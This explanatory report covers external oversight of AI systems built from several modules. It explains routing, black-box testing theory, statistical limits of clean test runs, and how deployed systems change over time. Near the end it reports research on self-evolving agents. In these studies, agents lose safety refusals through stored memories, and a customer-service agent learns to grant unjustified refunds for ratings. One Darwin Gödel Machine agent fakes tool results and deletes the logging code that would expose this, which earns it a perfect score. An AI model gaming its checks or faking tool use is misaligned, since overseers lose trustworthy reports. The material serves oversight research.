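# External oversight of multi-component AI systems that change their internal structure

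## What is a composite AI system, and what can an outside overseer see of it?

A composite AI system is an AI product made of several interacting modules, at least one of them a trained model. Examples include a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers and a customer-service product that sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. The modules and the way they fit together can change while the product keeps its name and web address.

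External oversight means judging such a system from outside the team that built it. Regulators, auditors and business customers all do this, often knowing only what they put into the system and what comes out. How much they can establish this way, and where this method fails, is a new form of an old engineering question about black boxes, devices whose workings people cannot see.

### The parts and their arrangement

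A module is a part of a composite system with its own inputs and outputs. It may be a language model, a search index, a filter that blocks certain answers, or a few lines of code that count votes. Researchers usually call the whole a compound AI system, a term from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research group. In AIhub's *The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems* (2024), the group defined it as a system that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components". The survey *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) excludes language models that have only been trained further, because that training refines the model without joining it to anything else.

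Control logic joins the modules. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the logic that determines which component processes an input, what context that component receives, and how the system combines the partial results.

A configuration is the full set of modules, settings and connections that serves a request at a given moment. Even a small system has many possible configurations. *Compass* (2026) counts them for a basic pipeline that fetches documents, ranks them and writes an answer from the best ones. With six choices of writing model, five of how many documents to fetch, four of ranking model and four of how many documents to keep, the pipeline has 6 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 480 configurations. All 480 share one layout. Adding, removing or reconnecting modules creates more, and for oversight these count as different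 configurations too.

Two kinds of module come up constantly. A router decides which other module handles a request. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools; Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes it as the system that "processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls, and returns results". (An evaluation harness is something else, the software that runs tests on a model and grades the answers.)

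### Two products with routing inside

Microsoft sells a standalone router, called "model router", through Foundry, its cloud service for AI models. Customers can send it prompts as if it were a single language model. The router is itself a small trained model. According to Microsoft, it processes the whole request, including the earlier conversation and any tool definitions, to assess the task and its difficulty. It then estimates which model in its pool would do best on the prompt and forwards the prompt to that model.

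The customer's settings affect which model the router picks. According to Microsoft's *Model router*, the default mode considers every model whose quality is within a small range of the best model's for that prompt, for example 1% to 2%, and picks the most cost-effective. In cost mode the router widens the range, for example to 5% or 6%, and in quality mode it does not consider price. If a model in the default pool has a temporary fault, the router sends the request to the next most suitable one. The reply comes from the single deployment the customer called and includes a field naming the model that answered.

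Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a less obvious router. It combines a large language model with a set of classifiers, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes as smaller AI systems that detect risky requests and harmful outputs. When a classifier flags a request, the product can rerun it on another model. In October 2026, that model was Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including saved memory, web search results and files, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. At the launch in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reported that switches happened in under 5% of sessions on average.

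The chat apps notify users of the switch and show the name of the model that answered. Programmers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, which lets other software call the model, get no automatic switch unless they set one up. Two customers using "Fable 5" at the same time can therefore be using differently built systems.

### One module or several

How many modules a system has depends on who is counting. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a content-moderation service, which checks whether material breaks a platform's rules. An outside auditor who sends it text and gets back a verdict sees a single module. Its maker sees a language model, filters on the model's output, review queues and layers of customisation. A developer who builds the service into a larger product counts it as one part of that product, while for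 the auditor it may be the entire application.

The maker of a system can't always see all of it either. Companies buy parts from one another, and Neumann and Singh point out that each company can generally see and control only the parts it manages. A company may use an open model, whose weights anyone can inspect, but be unable to see inside the hosting service or the moderation filter around it.

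The number of modules in a system depends on the level of detail chosen. For oversight, the most useful level is probably the one at which somebody can replace or bypass a part on its own, since the system's structure can change at that level.

### Structural change

A structural change alters which modules exist, how they connect, or which of them handles a request. The operator (the company that runs the system) can add, remove or reconnect modules. Automatic routing can send two requests to different modules without a person deciding. The system can also change itself, for example when an agent (a model that acts through software tools) searches for a service that suits its task and starts using it.

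Not every change of configuration is structural. A developer who rewrites a model's instructions changes a setting and leaves the structure alone.

An operator can change the models in a composite system without changing its version label, as Microsoft did with its model router. In April 2026, Microsoft's *Model router* page still described the set of models behind each version as fixed, and listed 18 for the newest version. By June, Microsoft listed 28 and was adding models to that version "without changing the version identifier". By mid-November, Microsoft's catalogue entry, *model-router*, listed 43, and the version label was still 2025-11-18. Customers can opt out of these additions by choosing their own subset of models. InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) reported that when Microsoft refreshed the pool in the summer, customers who had done so did not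 receive the new models, while those on the default settings received them without redeploying anything.

Automatic routing can depend on how much a user has already used a model, rather than on the question. On ChatGPT's $200 plan, a user who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro gets answers from GPT-5.6 Thinking instead, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

### The overseers and their access

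An overseer is a person or body outside the developer's team that must judge the system. A regulator has to decide whether the system complies with the law, and what to order if it does not. An auditor has the narrower task of deciding whether a particular claim about the system is true. For example, New York City requires bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, 2024). The claim in that case is that the tool does not discriminate. A business customer has to decide whether to buy the system, which tasks to give it, and when to test it again.

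Government testing bodies are also overseers. They have to assess what a named model can do, and the result would be spoiled if another model silently replaced it during the test. The evaluation software of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) can let a Claude model fall back to another model during a test, and it records which model produced each answer.

What an overseer can see depends on the access that the developer grants or the law compels. Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds:

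- Black-box access is the ability to send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more.
- Grey-box access is black-box access plus some internal information, such as partial logs or the probabilities that a model assigned to each possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one).
- White-box access is full access to the system's internals, including a model's weights, which are the numbers that training has set, and its activations, which are the values it computes while it works on an input.
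- Outside-the-box access is access to information about how the developer built the system and how the operator runs it, such as code, documentation and internal test results.

The first three kinds of access form a scale, with many levels in between. Outside-the-box access is separate from that scale, and an overseer can have it alone or with any of the others. An auditor who has only the documentation can read about the system but cannot query it.

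Casper and colleagues illustrate white-box access mainly with the internals of a single neural network. In a composite system, an overseer may have different levels of access to different modules. Full access to a model's weights does not include access to the router in front of it. The field in which Microsoft names the model that answered gives customers a little internal information, and therefore slightly more than black-box access to the router.

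### A benefits-claims assistant

Here is an invented example that has most of these features and is small enough to follow by hand. A software supplier builds and runs a claims assistant for a public agency that pays housing support. Applicants send in a form and their payslips. The assistant, which has nine modules, approves or refuses each claim and returns a short letter giving the reasons.

| Module | What it does |
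|---|---|
| Router | Reads the claim and any notes in the memory, then sends the claim to the small or the large model |
| Small model | Extracts the facts of a simple claim (income, rent, household size) and writes the letter |
| Large model | Does the same for difficult claims, more slowly and at a higher price |
| Three eligibility checkers | Each reads the extracted facts and votes "eligible" or "not eligible"; the majority decides |
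| Output filter | Holds back a letter that contradicts the vote or contains another person's data |
| Retry unit | Repeats a step, on the other model if necessary, when a module fails or the filter holds back a letter |
| Memory | Stores notes that the assistant writes for itself after a claim |

The regulator has black-box access. It can submit test claims for made-up applicants and read the decisions and letters that come back. It does not know that the system has nine modules and a router.

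Suppose the regulator submits a claim for a cleaner with two children. The income limit for a household of three is £1,900 a month. Her payslips show £1,840 in regular wages and a £150 back-payment, which does not count as income under the agency's rules.

The router finds no relevant note in the memory, rates the claim as simple and sends it to the small model. The small model cannot interpret the back-payment and leaves the income field empty. The retry unit detects the empty field and runs the claim again on the large model, which enters the wages and lists the back-payment separately. Two of the checkers leave out the back-payment, arrive at £1,840 and vote "eligible". The third includes it, arrives at £1,990 and votes "not eligible". The assistant approves the claim by two votes to one. The large model writes the letter, and the filter holds nothing back.

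Afterwards the assistant stores a note in its memory saying that claims with back-payments should go straight to the large model. When the next such claim arrives, the router will read the note and skip the small model. The note is a structural change, and the system made it without help from anyone at the supplier.

The regulator now has two documents: the claim it submitted and the letter it received. The letter approves the claim on the grounds that the income of £1,840 is below the £1,900 limit. It does not mention the empty field, the second attempt, the split vote or the new note.

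## What can be learned about a system from its inputs and outputs alone?

The regulator of the claims assistant has a record of what it sent in and what came back. Engineers, doctors and managers can often learn a good deal from records like this. The classic account of how to do it is in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) by W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Ashby took the black box from electrical engineering, where an engineer receives a sealed box with input and output terminals and has to work out what he can about its contents. In one of his examples, the box is a secret bomb-sight that has become defective, and somebody has to decide, without opening it, whether to return it for repair or scrap it.

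### Ashby's procedure

The experimenter first decides which inputs to use and which outputs to watch. The data are then always a list of times with the input and output at each, which Ashby called the protocol. An experimenter who knows nothing about the system has no reason to prefer one order of inputs to another, so varying them at random is as good a method as any. Once the list is long enough, the experimenter sorts it by what followed what and looks for regularities.

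Ashby worked through a box with two input settings, α and β, and four possible outputs, f, g, h and j. His protocol has 17 observations, which give 16 steps from one output to the next:

| Input setting | After f | After g | After h | After j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f (3 times) | j (once) | j (3 times) | f (twice) |
| β | h (3 times) | never observed | h (twice) | f (twice) |

No cell of the table contains two different results, so in the recorded observations the input setting and the present output determine the next output. The experimenter can use the table to predict the box's next output without knowing anything about its internal mechanism.

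The cell for state g and input β is empty, and more testing can't fill it because nothing in the table leads back to g. Ashby called such states inaccessible. His examples are a new type of enemy mine that explodes during the investigation, and an animal or person that learns during an experiment and can't return to its untrained state. A psychologist gets around this by testing a new individual. The regulator of the claims assistant has the same difficulty, because its test claim about a back-payment left a note in the assistant's memory. Sending the same claim again would test an assistant that already has the note.

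Ashby gave two remedies for cases where the same input leads to different results. The experimenter can take more variables into account, like a chemist who finds that a reaction becomes predictable once he allows for traces of chloride. Or the experimenter can give up predicting single steps and see whether the averages are stable. Auditors of AI systems mostly use averages, since a language model's wording often varies when the same prompt is repeated.

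The method can't reveal how the parts of the box connect. Ashby drew several electrical networks that all conduct only when two relays are both on, and noted that there are indefinitely many more. He also described a heavy wheel on a spring and an electrical circuit that, with the right settings, no test of inputs and outputs could tell apart. In the claims assistant, the regulator couldn't distinguish three checkers that vote from a single checker that always reaches the decision their majority would reach. If the regulator cares only about the decisions, it doesn't need to know which design the assistant uses.

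### Beer's two aphorisms

Stafford Beer, who had been production controller of a steelworks, applied these ideas to management. A manager can't follow everything that happens in a plant, so he has to control operations he can only partly see. Beer held that one need not enter a black box to understand the nature of the function it performs or to calculate the variety it may generate. He stated these as two "regulatory aphorisms" in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), and the *Glossary of rules for the viable system* reprints them.

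Beer's *The Viable System Model* (1989) follows Ashby in using "variety" to mean the number of distinguishable states of a system. Suppose the regulator describes each housing claim by five yes-or-no facts, such as whether the income is over the limit. This gives 2⁵ = 32 kinds of claim. The assistant can approve or refuse each kind, so it could be following any of 2³² (about 4.3 billion) different decision rules. The regulator can calculate this number without examining any of the assistant's modules.

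It can also use just 32 test claims to find out which of the 4.3 billion rules the assistant follows, if the five facts are all that affects the decision and the assistant always treats the same kind of claim the same way. Much of the appeal of black-box management comes from cases like this, where a few tests rule out billions of possibilities.

According to the same theory, an overseer needs a range of responses. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, only variety in a regulator's responses can reduce the variety of outcomes. If the regulator always responds in the same way, outcomes vary as much as the disturbances do, and having two responses can at best halve that variety. An agency that can only switch the claims assistant on or off has no good response to a fault that affects only back-payments. If it can also send back-payment claims to human staff, it can correct the fault without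 knowing which module caused it. Beer did not want managers to depend on outputs alone, and his model of an organisation includes an audit channel for inspecting operations directly.

### The modern case for black-box audits

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, asked what minimum access an auditor of an AI system needs. They compared access to the training data, the training procedure, the design of the untrained model and the finished model. Developers can train very different models from the same data, with the same procedure or on the same design, so an auditor who has studied any of these still doesn't know how the finished model behaves. Querying the finished model, which Cen and Alur compare to crash-testing a car, gives evidence about what the public will use.

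They list other advantages of testing a system through its inputs and outputs. The developer does not have to reveal its code or data. The auditor can try situations that have not yet arisen, including before release. The same test works on systems of any design, as long as their inputs and outputs have the same form. Queries are also easy to repeat, unlike tests of a human process. To test a company's hiring for discrimination in this way, an auditor would have to gather everyone involved in hiring and give them applications to assess, and they could hide their real preferences while the auditor was watching.

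When a composite system is tested through its inputs and outputs, the result also reflects anything that goes wrong between components, because a test claim passes through the router, the models, the checkers and the filter in the same order as a real claim.

Two of these arguments need qualifying when the system changes. Cen and Alur are right that an auditor need not devise a new test when the developer changes the architecture, but the old results may no longer hold, because they describe the old architecture. They also write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the auditor tests the same configuration that the public uses, and with a product like Claude Fable 5 the two may differ.

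Cen and Alur treat black-box access as a minimum and say it can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues hold that a rigorous audit needs more than this access.

### Monitors that check rules over time

Many rules for an AI product concern the order of events, so an auditor can't check them one answer at a time. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) adapted a technique from the monitoring of safety-critical systems to check such rules. Their method, TRAC, needs only the sequence of inputs and outputs.

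Suppose the claims assistant must never refuse a claim for missing documents before it has asked for them. An analyst first writes this rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language that adds terms such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually" to "and", "or" and "not". A program called the labeller, which may itself be a language model, then reads each exchange and marks whether the assistant asked for documents and whether it refused the claim for lack of them. After each exchange, the monitor rewrites the rule to keep only the part still to be fulfilled. If the assistant refuses first, nothing it does later can undo the violation, so the monitor reports it and the step at which it occurred. If the assistant asks first, it has complied, and the monitor can drop the rule for that claim.

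Alamdari and colleagues proved that the monitor's verdicts are correct for any rule in this language, provided the labeller never makes a mistake. Real labellers do make mistakes, so they also ran experiments in which AI agents delivered packages, cooked a meal and took a measurement in simulated worlds, under rules about the order of events. They then looked for violations in the logs. TRAC with a language model as labeller found violations more accurately than language models that read the log and judged it directly. Even small labelling models with TRAC did better than the largest models judging alone. Giving the judges the correct labels did not reliably help them, which suggests that their difficulty was in following events over time. The experiments favour the method because they used only rules that the logic can express, and a rule such as "treat applicants with respect" would be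 much harder to write down.

The logic also affects how a regulator should word its rules. At any moment the monitor has a finite record, and it can give one of three verdicts: violated, satisfied, or neither yet. A finite record cannot confirm a rule that something must never happen, because it may still happen later. It also cannot refute a rule that something must happen eventually. If a rule requires only that applicants eventually receive a decision, the monitor cannot report a violation even after an applicant has waited eight months, because the decision may still come. If the rule sets a deadline of 30 days, the monitor can report a violation once the deadline passes without a decision.

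Monitoring still works well when a system's structure changes, because it checks what the system has already done. If the supplier replaces a model overnight, the monitor checks the next morning's letters against the same rules. But a regulator that can only submit claims for made-up applicants can monitor only its own tests, unless the agency or the supplier shares the letters sent to real applicants.

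Alamdari and colleagues also built a version of the monitor that predicts violations by sampling possible next outputs and intervenes when the risk is too high. It can have the system try again, add a reminder to the instructions, or take the answer from a more cautious model. Every agent they tested broke fewer rules with at least one of these methods. However, such a monitor is itself a module of the system, and it acts as a router when it switches models.

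### Moore's theorem

In the year Ashby's book was published, the American mathematician Edward F. Moore proved that no amount of testing can identify an unknown machine with certainty. He meant a finite state machine, which has a fixed set of internal states and a rule that gives the next state for each state and input. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) quotes his result that, for any machine and any finite experiment on it, other machines would have given the same results, although some further experiment would tell them apart.

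The experimenter's table of observed steps may be the machine's complete table, or it may be part of the table of a larger machine with states that the experiment never reached. The observations are consistent with both, so they can establish a minimum number of states but cannot establish a maximum.

Suppose the claims assistant has decided 3,000 test claims correctly. This record fits a machine that always decides correctly, but it also fits one that counts the claims and refuses every one after the 3,000th. Commercial AI products do contain counters, such as the one that enforces ChatGPT's weekly limit, so the second machine is less contrived than it may sound.

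Testing is still useful despite Moore's theorem. Fields points out that scientists can build models from what they observe and use them to design further experiments. They can't assume, however, that a model is complete. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) compares this position to Karl Popper's account of science, in which the next observation could always refute a theory.

Fields also derives a version of the theorem that bears on changing systems. No finite series of observations can show that the same physical system produced all of them. In his example, an observer has only a Geiger counter. A cobalt source one metre away and a caesium source four times as strong but two metres away both typically give a reading of 3. If somebody exchanged one for the other, the observer's records would look the same. A regulator that recognises the claims assistant by its name and letters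 is in a similar position.

*Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces* (2016) proves that one learning program will eventually arrive at a correct model of a machine that stays fixed, if every possible sequence of inputs appears at some point. But an observer cannot tell from the record whether the model is correct yet, and the guarantee no longer applies if the machine changes along the way.

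### Testing with a limit on hidden states

An overseer can get certainty from a finite number of tests by assuming something about a black box beforehand. Conformance testing, a branch of computer science, uses this approach to check whether the box behaves in the same way as a specification written as a finite state machine.

In the 1970s M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow independently found a procedure, now called the W-method, that turns a specification into a finite list of tests. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains that if a box passes every test and has no more states than the specification, it gives the correct output for every possible input sequence, even though there are infinitely many. This conclusion is far stronger than ordinary testing supports, and it depends on the limit on the number of states.

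A tester who suspects that the box has extra states can allow for them, at a price. As *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) sets out, each test has three parts. It begins with inputs that bring the machine to a known state, continues with a sequence that explores from there, and ends with inputs that reveal which state the machine has reached. The tester has to try every possible exploring sequence, up to a length one greater than the number of extra states allowed. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), with n states in the specification, k possible inputs and e extra states, the number of tests grows in proportion to

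n² × kᵉ⁺¹

The number of extra states is in the exponent, so each one multiplies the work by k.

A combination lock shows why the tester can't avoid this. The lock has ten buttons and opens after one particular sequence of six presses. Suppose the specification describes a box that stays shut whatever anyone presses, which takes only one state. The real lock needs six states, one for each number of correct presses so far, from zero to five. It has five extra states, so the tester must try all 10⁶ (one million) sequences of six presses. A tester who allowed for only four extra states would try all 100,000 sequences of five presses, resetting the lock each time. The lock would stay shut, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it never opens.

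The claims assistant's memory could produce this kind of fault. Suppose there are ten kinds of claim, and the notes in the memory lead to a wrong refusal only after six claims of particular kinds arrive in a certain order. To be sure of finding the fault, the regulator might have to submit a million sequences of six claims, clearing the memory before each one. With 3,000 test claims, it could try 500 sequences, or 0.05% of the total.

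Nobody outside the system can say how many extra states to allow for. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) notes that a small limit typically can't be justified for a black box, since each additional true-or-false variable can double the number of states. Twenty yes-or-no notes in the assistant's memory would allow more than a million combinations (2²⁰). *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016), on testing real software, also notes that an upper limit is hard to estimate in practice.

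The standard methods require identical outputs, but a language model can word two acceptable answers differently. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) extends several of these methods, including the W-method, to outputs that only have to be similar. Their guarantee still holds if the tester has inputs for which the states' outputs differ more than the original methods require, but it can fail otherwise. Such inputs may be hard to find for a system whose answers all look alike.

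### What a run of clean tests supports

Most overseers don't need certainty about every possible input. They need to know that failures are rare enough, and a simple piece of statistics called the rule of three covers the case in which the tests have found none. Suppose the assistant fails on a share p of all claims, and the regulator submits n independent test claims. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean record is the solution of

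(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 3,000 clean tests, the regulator can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The 95% means that if the true rate were 0.1% or higher, at least 95 out of 100 such series of tests would have contained a failure. To support a limit of 0.01%, the regulator needs 30,000 clean tests.

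Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test of this sort because it resembles legal procedure. The auditor starts from a presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it has to bring the evidence. The legal presumption matters a great deal when there are few tests. If the assistant is presumed to fail too often, ten clean tests do very little to overturn that, because they only support an upper limit of about 26% on its failure rate. If the assistant is presumed acceptable, the same ten tests leave the presumption standing and the supplier passes.

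The rule of three requires independent tests. If the regulator writes 300 claims and submits each in ten slightly different wordings, it may have little more evidence than 300 tests would give. The test claims also have to resemble the real ones, and the failure rate has to stay the same throughout, a condition that structural change breaks.

Suppose the regulator submits 300 claims a month for ten months, and the assistant decides all 3,000 correctly. The supplier replaced the small model at the end of the ninth month, so only the last 300 claims tested the present configuration. They support an upper limit of 3/300, or 1%, on the error rate. If the agency handles 200,000 claims a year, the regulator can conclude only that fewer than 2,000 decisions a year are wrong, rather than fewer than 200.

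All 3,000 results together still support a limit of 0.1% on the average failure rate over the ten months. But an assistant that never failed in the first nine months and has failed on 1% of claims since then would have exactly that average. To use the first 2,700 results as evidence about the current failure rate, the regulator would need some reason to think that the new small model is like the old one.

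The limit can also stop holding when every module stays the same. Suppose the router sent 10% of the 3,000 test claims, about 300, to the large model, and the system handled all 3,000 correctly. That result is compatible with a large model that fails on 1% of its claims and a small model that never fails, for an overall failure rate of 0.1%. If the router later sends half of all claims to the large model, the overall rate rises to 0.5%, five times the limit the regulator announced.

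In these examples the regulator knows when the change happened. If it doesn't, it can't tell which results to discard, and it has to use statistical tests to search the outputs for signs of the change.

### Machines that reset themselves

Ashby warned that the word "change" can mean two things when applied to a machine. A machine changes when it passes from one state to another, which is its behaviour. It also changes when somebody moves a switch that makes it follow a different rule. He called the position of the switch a parameter and insisted on distinguishing the two kinds of change. In the claims assistant, a claim moving from the router to a checker is part of the system's behaviour, while the arrival of a new small model is a change of parameter.

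In the late 1940s Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that moved its own switches. It had four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet that swung in response to electric currents from the other units and from itself. As long as the magnets stayed near the centre, the machine's settings didn't change. When a magnet swung too far, a switch in its unit stepped to a new, random setting, which changed how the unit responded to the currents. The switch kept stepping until the machine reached settings that held the magnets near the centre.

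An observer who saw only the magnets would have seen them disturbed, swing erratically and then settle. They looked the same as before the disturbance, but the machine had different settings and might respond differently to the next push. Anything the observer had learned about the old settings was now unreliable, and his own push could have caused the change. The regulator's test of the claims assistant had much the same effect, because it led to the note that altered the routing.

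Ashby later argued, in a 1962 paper on self-organising systems, that strictly speaking no machine can change its own rule, according to the biographical notes *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*. If the rule depends on the machine's present state, the machine has a single larger rule that never changes. The homeostat is then one fixed machine whose state includes the positions of its switches.

This view is useful for the claims assistant, whose notes and retries are part of one large fixed machine. In principle, the methods for fixed machines apply to it. But each setting that the system can give itself adds hidden states, and the amount of conformance testing needed rises exponentially with their number. If the supplier later installs a model from outside, the regulator's earlier tests cannot account for it, because it was not in the system when the regulator ran them.

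The problem is easier when the observer knows how a box can change. Ashby designed a small device, now called the Ashby Box, that is a standard example of a black box whose structure varies. *Learning the Ashby Box* (Cretu, 2019) describes how to build a simple observer and controller for boxes of this class, starting from an explicit statement of the assumptions behind the box's design. A regulator would need a similar statement from the supplier, such as an assurance that the assistant can alter its own routing but not its eligibility rules.

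### When black-box management is sound

An overseer can rely on inputs and outputs alone when its question is about the outputs and it can recognise a wrong one. The regulator invents its test applicants, so it knows the right decision for each one. These tests can show how often the assistant refuses eligible people, but not why it refuses them or whether the supplier took reasonable care.

The test claims also have to go through the same configuration as real claims, in roughly the same mix. If a supplier recognised the regulator's account and sent the test claims to the large model, it would make the results worthless without falsifying any of them.

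Testing a system through its inputs and outputs requires its hidden memory to be small or under control. In the example with ten kinds of claim, a supplier that cleared the memory after every claim would rule out faults that build up from one claim to the next. If the assistant then always treated the same kind of claim in the same way, the regulator would need ten tests instead of a million sequences. The supplier can clear the memory without showing the regulator any code, but the assistant would lose any benefit from its notes.

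The number of tests needed also depends on how much harm a single failure does. A wrong refusal of housing support is serious, but staff can correct it on appeal, and the agency can use the error to decide which claims the assistant should stop handling. If nobody can correct a failure, the acceptable rate may be one in a million, and the rule of three then requires about three million tests without a failure.

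Finally, the configuration has to stay the same long enough to be tested. A regulator that submits r claims a day needs about 3/(p × r) days without a structural change to support the conclusion that the failure rate is below p. At 100 claims a day, a limit of 0.1% takes 30 days. If the supplier changes the configuration every week, the regulator gets at most 700 tests of each configuration and can't support a limit below about 0.4%, however long it keeps testing.

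## How do composite AI systems change, and when does an audit finding stop applying?

If a regulator tests the claims assistant in March, the results describe the configuration running at that time. Whether they still apply in June depends on what has changed since. A new line in a model's instructions can invalidate a finding as thoroughly as a structural change, such as a new module.

### Updates by the operator

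The answers of a hosted AI service depend on more than its model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the model's weights, its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the documents it can retrieve, the classifiers that detect misuse, and the software and hardware that run everything. Providers update these layers on their own schedules, often without changing the product name, and usually for ordinary reasons such as maintenance, safety improvements or limited computing capacity.

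Suppose the supplier of the claims assistant tells both models to write shorter letters but leaves all nine modules unchanged. If the shorter letters leave out the applicant's right to appeal, an earlier finding that the letters are complete is now wrong, but a finding about the accuracy of the decisions probably still holds.

Operators also release updates to some users before others, or run two versions side by side to compare them. During that time, two configurations share one product name, and the regulator's test account may not get the one that most applicants get.

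### Routing that varies with the user, the place or the load

Routing can depend on the information a system has about the user. Neumann and Singh describe a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee types that he is feeling overwhelmed. The system looks up his recent messages about deadlines and late-night work, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. A crisis plan then goes to the language model that writes the reply, and the episode ends with a formal report. An auditor who types the same words from a new account, with no messages to look up, may never trigger the crisis branch.

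Location and account type can have similar effects. Ristea and Mavroudis mention versions for particular jurisdictions and extra policy layers for particular accounts. A second company may also host the same model, perhaps compressed to cut running costs or with its own filters. Tests of one company's version are then weak evidence about the other's.

Load can also change which model handles a claim. The claims assistant's router might send difficult claims to the small, weaker model whenever the large one has a long queue. If most applicants apply on the first working day of the month, a regulator that spreads its test claims evenly over the month would submit few on that day, and would underestimate how often difficult claims go to the small model.

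### Memories and tools that build up

In the examples so far, the operator has at least designed the alternatives. A system that learns from its own work may end up in a configuration that nobody chose. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) measured how this affects safety.

One of their experiments used SE-Agent, a coding agent that writes down strategies from past tasks and consults them later. It worked through a set of ordinary programming problems for three rounds, while its model's weights stayed the same. Before this, it refused 99.4% of the requests in a test that asks for harmful code. With its new strategies available, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced the harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

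Another experiment followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds. The agent stored its past cases with the customers' ratings, and the researchers tested it with ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. An auditor who tested the agent at round 50 would have had a good result that no longer applied by round 60.

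Agents can also write small programs for themselves and keep them as tools. Shao and colleagues tested agents on 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an ordinary archive file, for which it might write a tool, and then had to unpack an archive that could contain a malicious file path. Across eight models, the agents handled an average of 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

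These experiments leave open whether the agents had picked up something harmful. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues addressed this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) by collecting memories from harmless tasks only. They tested seven models on three sets of harmful requests for agents that browse the web or act in a simulated household. The attack success rate (the share of harmful requests the agent carried out) rose for every model on every set. On one set of web tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

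Longer prompts can by themselves alter a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control that replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was 37% at the start, 51% with memories and 38% with the extra instructions, so the content of the memories caused the increase. Their explanation is that a record of completed tasks shows an agent how to continue but seldom when to stop. Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer but also made them refuse more harmless requests.

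### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Some systems rearrange their modules to score better on a test. Shao and colleagues tried a program called AFlow, which searches for better ways of combining calls to a model. It started from a single call and ran for 20 rounds on harmless coding problems. In the best arrangement it found, the model gave three independent answers and a selection step picked one. The refusal rate for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the rate of producing it rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, even though the arrangement looks innocuous and engineers often build it by hand. The selection step favored more detailed answers, which could be more dangerous when the request was harmful.

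The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further and edits its own program code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, took the name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so their system tests each change instead. It starts with one coding agent, which has a language model and two simple tools, and then repeats the following steps:

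1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming problems.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a test built from real software projects, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same throughout, so an auditor who examined only the model would have found no change. All of the improvement came from the harness, including finer editing tools and a step in which a model compares several attempts and chooses the best.

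The researchers ran everything in isolated environments with time limits, kept a record of every version, and found no sign of harmful behaviour. A side experiment went less well. The language model sometimes wrote out the result of a tool it had never run. To catch this, the researchers had the agent's code mark real tool use, and a hidden program looked for imitations of those markers in the model's own text. They then asked the system to evolve agents that no longer faked tool results. After only two modifications, one agent had a perfect score of 2.0, but it had removed the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The check had nothing to detect, and the faking continued. Another agent had made real progress but scored 1.67, so an overseer who saw only the scores would have chosen the agent that disabled the check.

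In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people had written the procedure for deciding what to change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the system edit that procedure as well. Their system raised its score for predicting which research papers a conference would accept from 0.0 to 0.71, though part of the gain came from learning to answer in the required format. It also gave itself a persistent memory and a way to track its performance. In the main experiments, the researchers did not let the system change the tests or how it chose which agents to build on.

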